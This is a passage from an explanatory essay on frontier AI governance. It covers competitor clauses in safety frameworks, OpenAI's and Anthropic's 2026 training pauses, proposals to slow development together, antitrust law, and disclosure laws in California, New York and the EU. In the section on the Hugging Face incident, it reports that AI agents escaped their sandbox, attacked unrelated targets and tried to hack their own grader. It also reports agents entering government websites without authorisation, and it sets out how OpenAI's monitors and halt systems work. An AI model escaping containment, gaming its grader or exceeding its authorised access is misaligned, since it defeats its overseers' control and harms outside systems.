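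Other industries also compare risks, but usually to prevent standards from falling. In European transport, a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues remark that an aircraft maker would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it reduce safety because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people.

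Relaxing a safeguard could also expose a company to damages, because a company that once installed it would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Showing that rivals' models would have caused the harm anyway would not always help. Suppose a man works in five asbestos mines, and the dust from any two is enough to make him ill. Each owner can argue that he would have fallen ill without the dust from its mine, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

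### What a company would have to verify

A company must establish three facts to use a competitor clause honestly. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how a company would establish them.

To loosen its safety policy because of a rival, a company has to show that the rival's model has crossed the danger threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model needed them. Constantin reports that OpenAI underestimated an unreleased model in 2026 and so was not monitoring it when it broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For a rival's model, a company may have little evidence except published test scores, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or flattering. Joint testing can help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have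 evaluated each other's models, but a careless rival has little reason to take part.

The company then has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Some safeguards are secret, often for good security reasons, and others have no visible effect on a model's answers. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Since developers lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, they cannot reliably judge a rival's, and they have a commercial interest in finding them weak.

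Finally, the company has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk roughly unchanged. It would need to decide how large an increase in risk is acceptable, which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much. OpenAI calls an unacceptable increase "meaningful", and neither company quantifies its term.

The two companies' policies differ when evidence about rivals is unclear. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards if it cannot confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic's promises to delay, by contrast, apply only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in, and promises to use its best judgement in that case. Doubt could therefore release it from a promise to delay.

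### What strict standards can earn

The competitor clauses are based on the assumption that strict safety policies put a developer at a disadvantage, and they certainly can. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in adds about 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored work requires. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use the computing it saved to build a better model.

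But strict standards can also bring in money. Williams and colleagues describe a "trust premium" for companies with a reputation for safety. Such a company may find it easier to win customers, partners and talented staff, and it suffers less damage when something goes wrong. It also has a head start when regulation arrives and more influence over what the rules require.

Within days of loosening its safety policy, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Yet Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios. A week of downloads is not enough to tell whether the users Anthropic gained by refusing were worth more than the Defense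 Department business it lost.

The same customers seem not to have minded that Anthropic had just dropped its promise to pause. Customers can easily follow a public quarrel with the Pentagon, but few people read the appendix to a safety policy, so the trust premium depends on the precautions that customers notice. Employees can see much more. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of them, and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. A developer that relaxes a safeguard because a rival has none may keep its customers, but it will have to explain the decision to the employees who built the safeguard.

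## OpenAI's pauses of 2026 and the proposals to slow down together

Clauses that let a developer do less when a rival does less assume that a company that holds back alone will fall behind. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work without any promise that its rivals would stop too. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of that assumption.

### The Hugging Face incident

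In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems, and had compromised parts of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Astra, the model OpenAI was about to launch, was not involved. Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone. Amodei later described a swarm that behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". Its agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

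Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his own company, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

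OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm, because its safety framework had listed cybersecurity and autonomous action as dangers since 2023, but its monitoring was incomplete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on models its own staff were using and on its largest runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

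### What stopped, and what changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run them, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability, the top rating in its framework. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was much other work on Astra.

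OpenAI used the time to separate risky work more strictly from the internet and to build a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent working at machine speed could do a lot in that hour. The investigators also read the model's written reasoning where it is available, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to make models less likely to conceal their aims.

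Despite the new safeguards, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and on 20 September, about a month after the announcement, OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that had become more persistent in completing tasks. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

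The second pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person or system must first notice the problem and give the order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

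### What the pauses cost

In August OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, roughly 20 per cent in extra computing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a later statement by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman were arguing for rules to protect cautious companies from being left behind, so they had a reason to stress that cost.

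OpenAI's release dates show no obvious damage from the pauses. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the first pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, seven weeks after the second pause ended. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, which combines many benchmarks, and three points behind it on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

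A leading developer can therefore stop part of its training for about two weeks, do it again a month later, and still be close to the front. This disproves the claim that any restraint would ruin a developer commercially, but it is much weaker evidence about a six-month pause. If a rival gained one index point a week, it would gain two points during a two-week pause and 26 during a six-month pause, or more if its models were speeding up its research.

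Nobody can tell whether the pauses caused the three-point gap or OpenAI would have been behind anyway. Smaller experiments also continued. The timing may have helped too, because OpenAI was short of computing power, and chips that were not training a model could perhaps serve customers instead. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

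OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, also slowed down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions each team had to meet before it could go back. Product teams stopped developing new features. Safety experts whom Fortune (2026) consulted welcomed the pauses and controls at both companies, but some thought more was needed.

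Anthropic has since begun a longer delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on making models more capable. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied by January.

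Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, Semafor reported, but was now delaying a model on its own. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because a company that hasn't promised a delay can choose when to make one. But the delay weakens the claim that a frontier developer can't afford one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed, though one morning of trading is limited evidence.

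### Amodei's two plans

In his September essay Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the improvement of models without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

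The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have a similar arrangement with resident government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

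On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also wants to keep existing liability, so that a company that obeys the new law could still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about liability but thinks that what Anthropic offers as best practice is still "woefully inadequate".

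The speed limit is the most specific of the five. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

A fixed wait adds little delay while models take months to build. If a new generation takes 140 days, a 14-day wait adds 10 per cent. But if AI cut the building time to 14 days, the same wait would double the cycle. However fast the research became, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. The wait would slow development less than these figures suggest if the previous model can be used to continue the research during it.

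### OpenAI's common limits

A week before Amodei's second essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross, defined partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

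If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely options. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/4 × 1/4. In general, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token.

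OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores for the first time with the essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so these figures are its logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37 to 45 per cent. This seemingly small gain separates GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, from the newest models, which have solved open problems in mathematics.

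Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well at those scores. Developers rarely make forecasts like this one, which is useful because it ties a danger to a number that OpenAI can measure during training, though it has no date or probability. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports his warning that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves.

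Under his proposal, developers would stop at a first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as finding a method to succeed reading their written reasoning. He did not say where the limit should be. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits on superintelligence as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require developers to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than "surrender humanity's control over its own future" to build it. As Constantin points out, the essay does not set the first limit either, and it does not settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

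| Proposal | What a company is doing now | What waits for others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Anthropic lets in outside evaluators | Common limits among companies in democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments |
| Amodei, November | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, and delays pretraining | A law with five elements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days |
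| Pachocki, November | OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores | The first limit and the milestone for passing it |
| Altman and Brockman, November | OpenAI declares that it would forgo superintelligence if the alternative were losing control | Every threshold, and anyone to enforce it |

Even the entries in the middle column bind a company only as long as it wishes. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures first steps that it hopes to formalise, and the company has rewritten a promise before. Embedded evaluators could at least tell the public if it rewrote another. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded".

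### Can companies compare their scores?

Companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Smaller tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

Two models might predict a 1,000-word article equally well, each with a total score of 1,200. If one company divides the article into 1,200 tokens, its average is 1.0. If the other divides it into 1,600, its average is 0.75. Under a rule that companies must stop when their average falls below 0.8, only the second would have to stop. The remedy is to divide the total by the number of words, which gives both companies 1.2. OpenAI staff replied along these lines, saying that the adjustment was not hard and that they had not yet made a specific proposal.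 Davidmanheim complained that OpenAI had left its rivals to explain why the rule needed adjusting.

Other differences would remain, including the text each company trains on, and a shared set of test passages would only partly solve that. The more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

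Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubted that limits on finished models would slow the race much. Developers could keep improving their methods while they waited, then leap ahead when the pause ended or somebody stole the results. He would rather cap computing power or delay deployment. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more positive and called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. Another METR employee thought it better than computing power alone, because developers now get much more out of each chip. Pachocki's phrase was "perplexity and other measurements", and the limits would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

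Anthropic had said it preferred to test what models can do, but the blog criticised the company for not naming a concrete alternative and urged it to publish its own scores. Capability tests are closer to the harms people worry about, and they also cover the later stages of training. But they are easier to dispute, and a company can miss an ability it did not test for. Anthropic could publish both the scores and its capability test results without an agreement with OpenAI, and outsiders could then check one against the other.

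Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". In the race model, teams that know where their competitors stand usually take larger risks.

### "They are free to slow down"

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that companies are free to slow down without new rules. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay show that they can do so for weeks at a time. Altman came close to agreeing when, as Stanciuc recalls, he told a Salesforce conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. A developer that thinks its next model is dangerous can keep it in the laboratory, and the absence of a law does not excuse releasing it.

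Sacks's answer is less convincing as an argument against having a law. Companies would also be free not to slow down, and one that didn't could take business from those that did. People outside the companies would still bear the risk. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals, and in October he took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted a "reality check" on how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

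Jensen Huang is a long-standing dissenter. In June 2025, as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that developers who want safety should work in the open rather than ask people to trust work done in private. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the competing developers, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. His argument for openness is fair, but it supports embedded evaluators and published scores at least as well as it supports faster development.

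The hardest objection to slowing down is that if American companies do it and Chinese ones do not, the American lead shrinks, and the public is no safer if the dangerous system comes from somewhere else. Amodei takes this seriously, and one reason he gives for not stopping is the need to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. He replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China by other means. Mowshowitz supports three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, called MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei also welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

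The strength of this reply depends on the length of the delay. Six weeks would use up little of a several-month lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could use up all of it, unless export controls slowed Chinese developers by about as much or China agreed to slow down too. Embedded evaluators and better security don't depend on the size of the lead. Better security also helps to preserve it, because a competitor could catch up by stealing a model.

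### When slowing down together is illegal

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The main obstacle in the United States is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can pause by itself without making an agreement, but two companies that promise each other to pause may have made one, even if neither signs anything.

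Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A promise not to train any model beyond a certain score looks like a promise not to offer customers a better product. The companies could argue that it is a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently, but they could not be sure of winning. Customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses, and in the worst cases prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

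Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 without deciding whether it was true. It held that if competition endangers the public in some trade, Congress is the body that should make an exception. Frontier developers who agreed to slow down on the grounds that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

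The suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of delaying cleaner cars by using joint research on pollution controls to avoid competing over them. The companies settled. AI developers might likewise agree on a safety standard that suits them all and then have no reason to exceed it, or set one that a small newcomer could not afford to meet.

| What companies might do | Likely position under US competition law |
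|---|---|
| Each publishes its own scores, or pauses by its own decision | Lawful, provided there is no agreement behind it |
| They ask Congress together for a law | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| They research safety together or develop shared tests | Usually lawful if each stays free to compete |
| They exchange confidential release plans | Risky, because it makes collusion easier |
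| They agree to delay releases or cap capabilities | Very risky without government authority |
| They agree not to supply or deal with a company that refuses to join | Very risky, as a possible group boycott |

Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A customer or rival could still sue. Companies can also register a joint research venture under a 1984 law that limits damages to the actual loss and requires courts to weigh the venture's benefits. They can send sensitive information to an independent evaluator instead of to each other, and the evaluator can confirm whether each company has met a standard without revealing anyone's plans.

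None of this clearly covers an agreement to cap capabilities. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used it during the pandemic to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. It is uncertain whether officials could also use it for an agreement to build less of something rather than supply more. Congress could settle the question with a narrow exemption for safety agreements, ideally one that expires, requires the companies to publish their terms, and bars them from discussing prices or customers.

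A law that made every developer wait 60 days would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need to reach an agreement. It would also apply to a company that would never have signed one. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democrats, whose leaders want legislation on AI, will take control of both houses of Congress in January, but that the White House may not welcome a bill.

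## Laws that make developers explain risks: California, New York and the European Union

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to disclose dangers, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027, but no law yet requires developers to slow down. As with securities law, every company covered faces the same penalty for failing to disclose, so a candid developer is at less of a disadvantage against its rivals.

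California's law, SB 53, is the successor to a stricter bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original bill would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text leaves out this duty of precaution.

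The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to follow those rules. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others have to show compliance another way.

The table draws on California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU act and code.

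| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | All general-purpose models, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Who has the fullest duties** | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Same | Any developer of a model with "systemic risk" |
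| **Serious risk** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
| **Published** | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed |
| **Sent to the regulator** | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Notice that a model has crossed the threshold, and a full risk report |
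| **Incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforced by** | Attorney general | Attorney general and a state financial regulator | European Commission |

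### What changes for a developer

Most frontier developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. California's main change was to require large developers to follow their frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. A company that set itself a limit on lying and then released a model that far exceeded it, as xAI did in 2025, would now have to defend its reading of that limit to a state official. The law also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

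A developer can still change its promises if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore permits changes like Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 from its promise to pause. It also allows clauses that let a developer loosen its safeguards when rivals do less. Because developers can be fined for breaking their promises, the law may even encourage them to make fewer and vaguer ones.

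One detail in both state laws weakens the argument from competition. The laws exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose model. A developer can therefore defend its model's advice on nerve gas by showing that a textbook gives similar advice, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot does.

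The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine would cost the same developer $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. In the disclosure game, a $1 million penalty deters silence only if the developer gains very little from it, and hiding a serious danger before a major launch could be worth far more. A fine would also bring bad publicity and perhaps private lawsuits, which add to the deterrent, but the $1 million alone seems unlikely to change a developer's decision.

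SB 53 requires even less of smaller companies. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above California's threshold would have to publish basic information and report critical incidents, but it would not need a framework, and the fines apply only to large developers. These lighter rules could apply to a reckless newcomer, the kind of rival that a careful developer in a race worries about. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be needed.

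*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues more broadly that laws built on safety frameworks enforce the developer's idea of tolerable risk, because the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Safety standards in other industries are supposed to reflect society's idea of tolerable risk. This is a fair description of the two American laws, because neither legislature specified how much risk is too much. It fits the EU less well, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

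### A model that can find security flaws

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue plans to release a model on 1 March 2027 in the United States and Europe. The model can find unknown flaws in common software and write programs that exploit them. The developer has signed the EU code.

| | What regulators learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | The EU gets notice within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will cross the threshold. California and New York get confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from staff using it. | Nothing about this model |
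| **By release day** | The EU gets a report on the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. | Under both state laws, the model's intended uses, a summary of the risk assessments and their results, and how far outside evaluators took part |
| **After an incident** | All three get reports. | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 in California and from 2028 in New York |

The code allows a short delay in sending the full report to the Commission if the developer has good reason. New York would also require the developer to file its statement of ownership and contacts and pay its share of the regulator's costs before release. A developer that failed to do so would face a fine of $1,000 a day.

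Suppose that on 5 April the developer discovers that the model has deceived its monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer would have to report this to New York by 8 April and to California by 20 April. Under the EU code, it would have two days to report if the deception led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach and ten if it led to a death.

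A hospital that runs the vulnerable software would get the least information, and get it last. The state laws let the developer publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the hospital may get its warning just as criminals get the model. The developer may also redact details to protect cybersecurity or public safety, though it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It makes sense to withhold the flaws themselves, but the developer could safely announce a month ahead that a model with this ability was coming. None of the three laws requires such notice, which would give hospitals time to install overdue updates.

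The state definitions have a stranger gap for cyberattacks, which count towards catastrophic risk only if the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directed the model and checked each step, the attack would fall outside that part of the definition, even if it did $2 billion of damage. Help with biological or chemical weapons counts whether or not a person is in charge. The EU code comes closer to what the hospital needs, because it includes large-scale hacking among the risks to assess, whether or not a person directs it. Both state laws would still require a developer to follow its own framework if that framework covers hackers, but the developer again chooses whether to include them.

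The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a useful test of the incident rules. Three of California's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether an escape from a closed testing environment meets that description. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but a company that wanted to keep it quiet could have argued that it didn't have to disclose it.

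### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws requires a forecast of how a model will affect employment or education. A developer that expected its next model to replace half of all junior accountants could comply with SB 53 without saying so, since job losses are not among the harms that the law defines. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", which is broad enough to cover job losses. But the EU's code of practice lists only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

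The EU's manipulation category covers some of the effects a model can have on public opinion, such as helping someone distort the beliefs of a large population. It is harder to fit in a gradual change in opinion that results from millions of people asking the same few chatbots about politics, because this can happen without anyone intending it. The American definitions exclude both.

California's SB 53 counts a risk of death or serious injury as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If 60 people died after separate conversations with a chatbot, the law would not count their deaths as one catastrophe. In the EU, a single death can be a serious incident if an AI system contributed to it. California covers some of these cases in another law, SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal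 thoughts and lets people sue over violations.

Singhal notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. The attorney general can fine a company for failing to report an accident, but the victims get nothing from the fine and must rely on existing negligence and product liability law. New York's RAISE Act bars private lawsuits over violations, and a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

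Incident reports might not help a victim much. In California, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Singhal wants reports to record "who decided, not only what the model did". For example, a report that an agent escaped its test environment would be more useful if it also named the manager who approved the test and the safeguard the team left out. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which protects secrets and may encourage honesty, but also means that a victim's lawyer cannot get a copy that way.

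### Who should have to prove it?

Under Singhal's proposal, a developer could register how it trains and runs its models with a public authority, which would then assess it against a recognised standard. A developer that chose not to disclose this information would be accountable for every reported effect of its model unless it could show that the model did not cause it, whereas normally the victim has to prove the connection.

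The argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the developer may have evidence that the injured party lacks. If a model gave a small firm faulty code that wiped its customer records, the developer may have the conversation, the test results and the earlier complaints, while the firm may have only an empty database. The rule would also discourage secrecy, so more companies would choose to register. It would therefore help enforce the duty to explain as well as the duty to answer for harm.

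California's law already shifts the burden of proof to developers in some disputes with employees. If a developer dismisses a safety tester who reported a danger, the tester must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. The reasoning is similar to that of Singhal's proposal, since the company knows why it acted and the employee can only infer it. But Singhal's proposal seems to require only a report of harm before the burden shifts.

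Who has to prove the claim makes a large difference when many reports are mistaken. Suppose 1,000 people report that a model harmed them, and it did harm 100 of them. If the developer has to disprove each claim and does so for 80 per cent of the mistaken ones, it pays 280 people, of whom 180 were not harmed by the model. If people have to prove their own claims and only a fifth of the 100 who were harmed succeed, the developer pays 20 people and the other 80 get nothing. Both results are unjust, and which is worse depends on how good the developer's records are and how hard it is for victims to get them.

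Records would not help with some effects. A graduate who can't find work might blame a model, and no developer could prove that interest rates or a weak economy were responsible instead. The rule would also push companies to keep every conversation in case they needed it in court, which many users would hate. Singhal accepts that the choice would slow development, but slower development would also be a loss for people who benefit from these systems.

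Similar proposals exist for simpler software. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes a study of 47 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The study's researchers wanted to require developers and deployers to show that such tools are not harmful. This requirement is easier to meet for a tool with one purpose than for a general model, which has no fixed list of uses to test.

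A narrower rule would keep most of the advantage. The victim would first show a plausible link between the model and a specific loss. The developer would then have to hand over the relevant records, or the court would presume the link. The EU's new product liability rules already allow something close to this. The burden of proof would shift to the developer only for facts it controls, and the unemployed graduate would still have to show a plausible link.

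### Governments with power but little information

Governments can act quickly, as the United States did on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an export-control directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's best models. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that Anthropic said the directive required it to cut off foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone to ensure it complied, so reports that Washington shut them down are not quite right.

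Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted organisations that defend against cyberattacks (Constantin 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), after reviewing national security concerns. Before access returned, Anthropic added a filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws, according to Kanchwala (*Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

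A developer could not have done this to a rival, and no court would have acted as quickly. This is the strongest practical reason for giving governments the main responsibility for precautions. Governments can bind every company, and elected governments, unlike companies, have a mandate to decide which risks the public should run.

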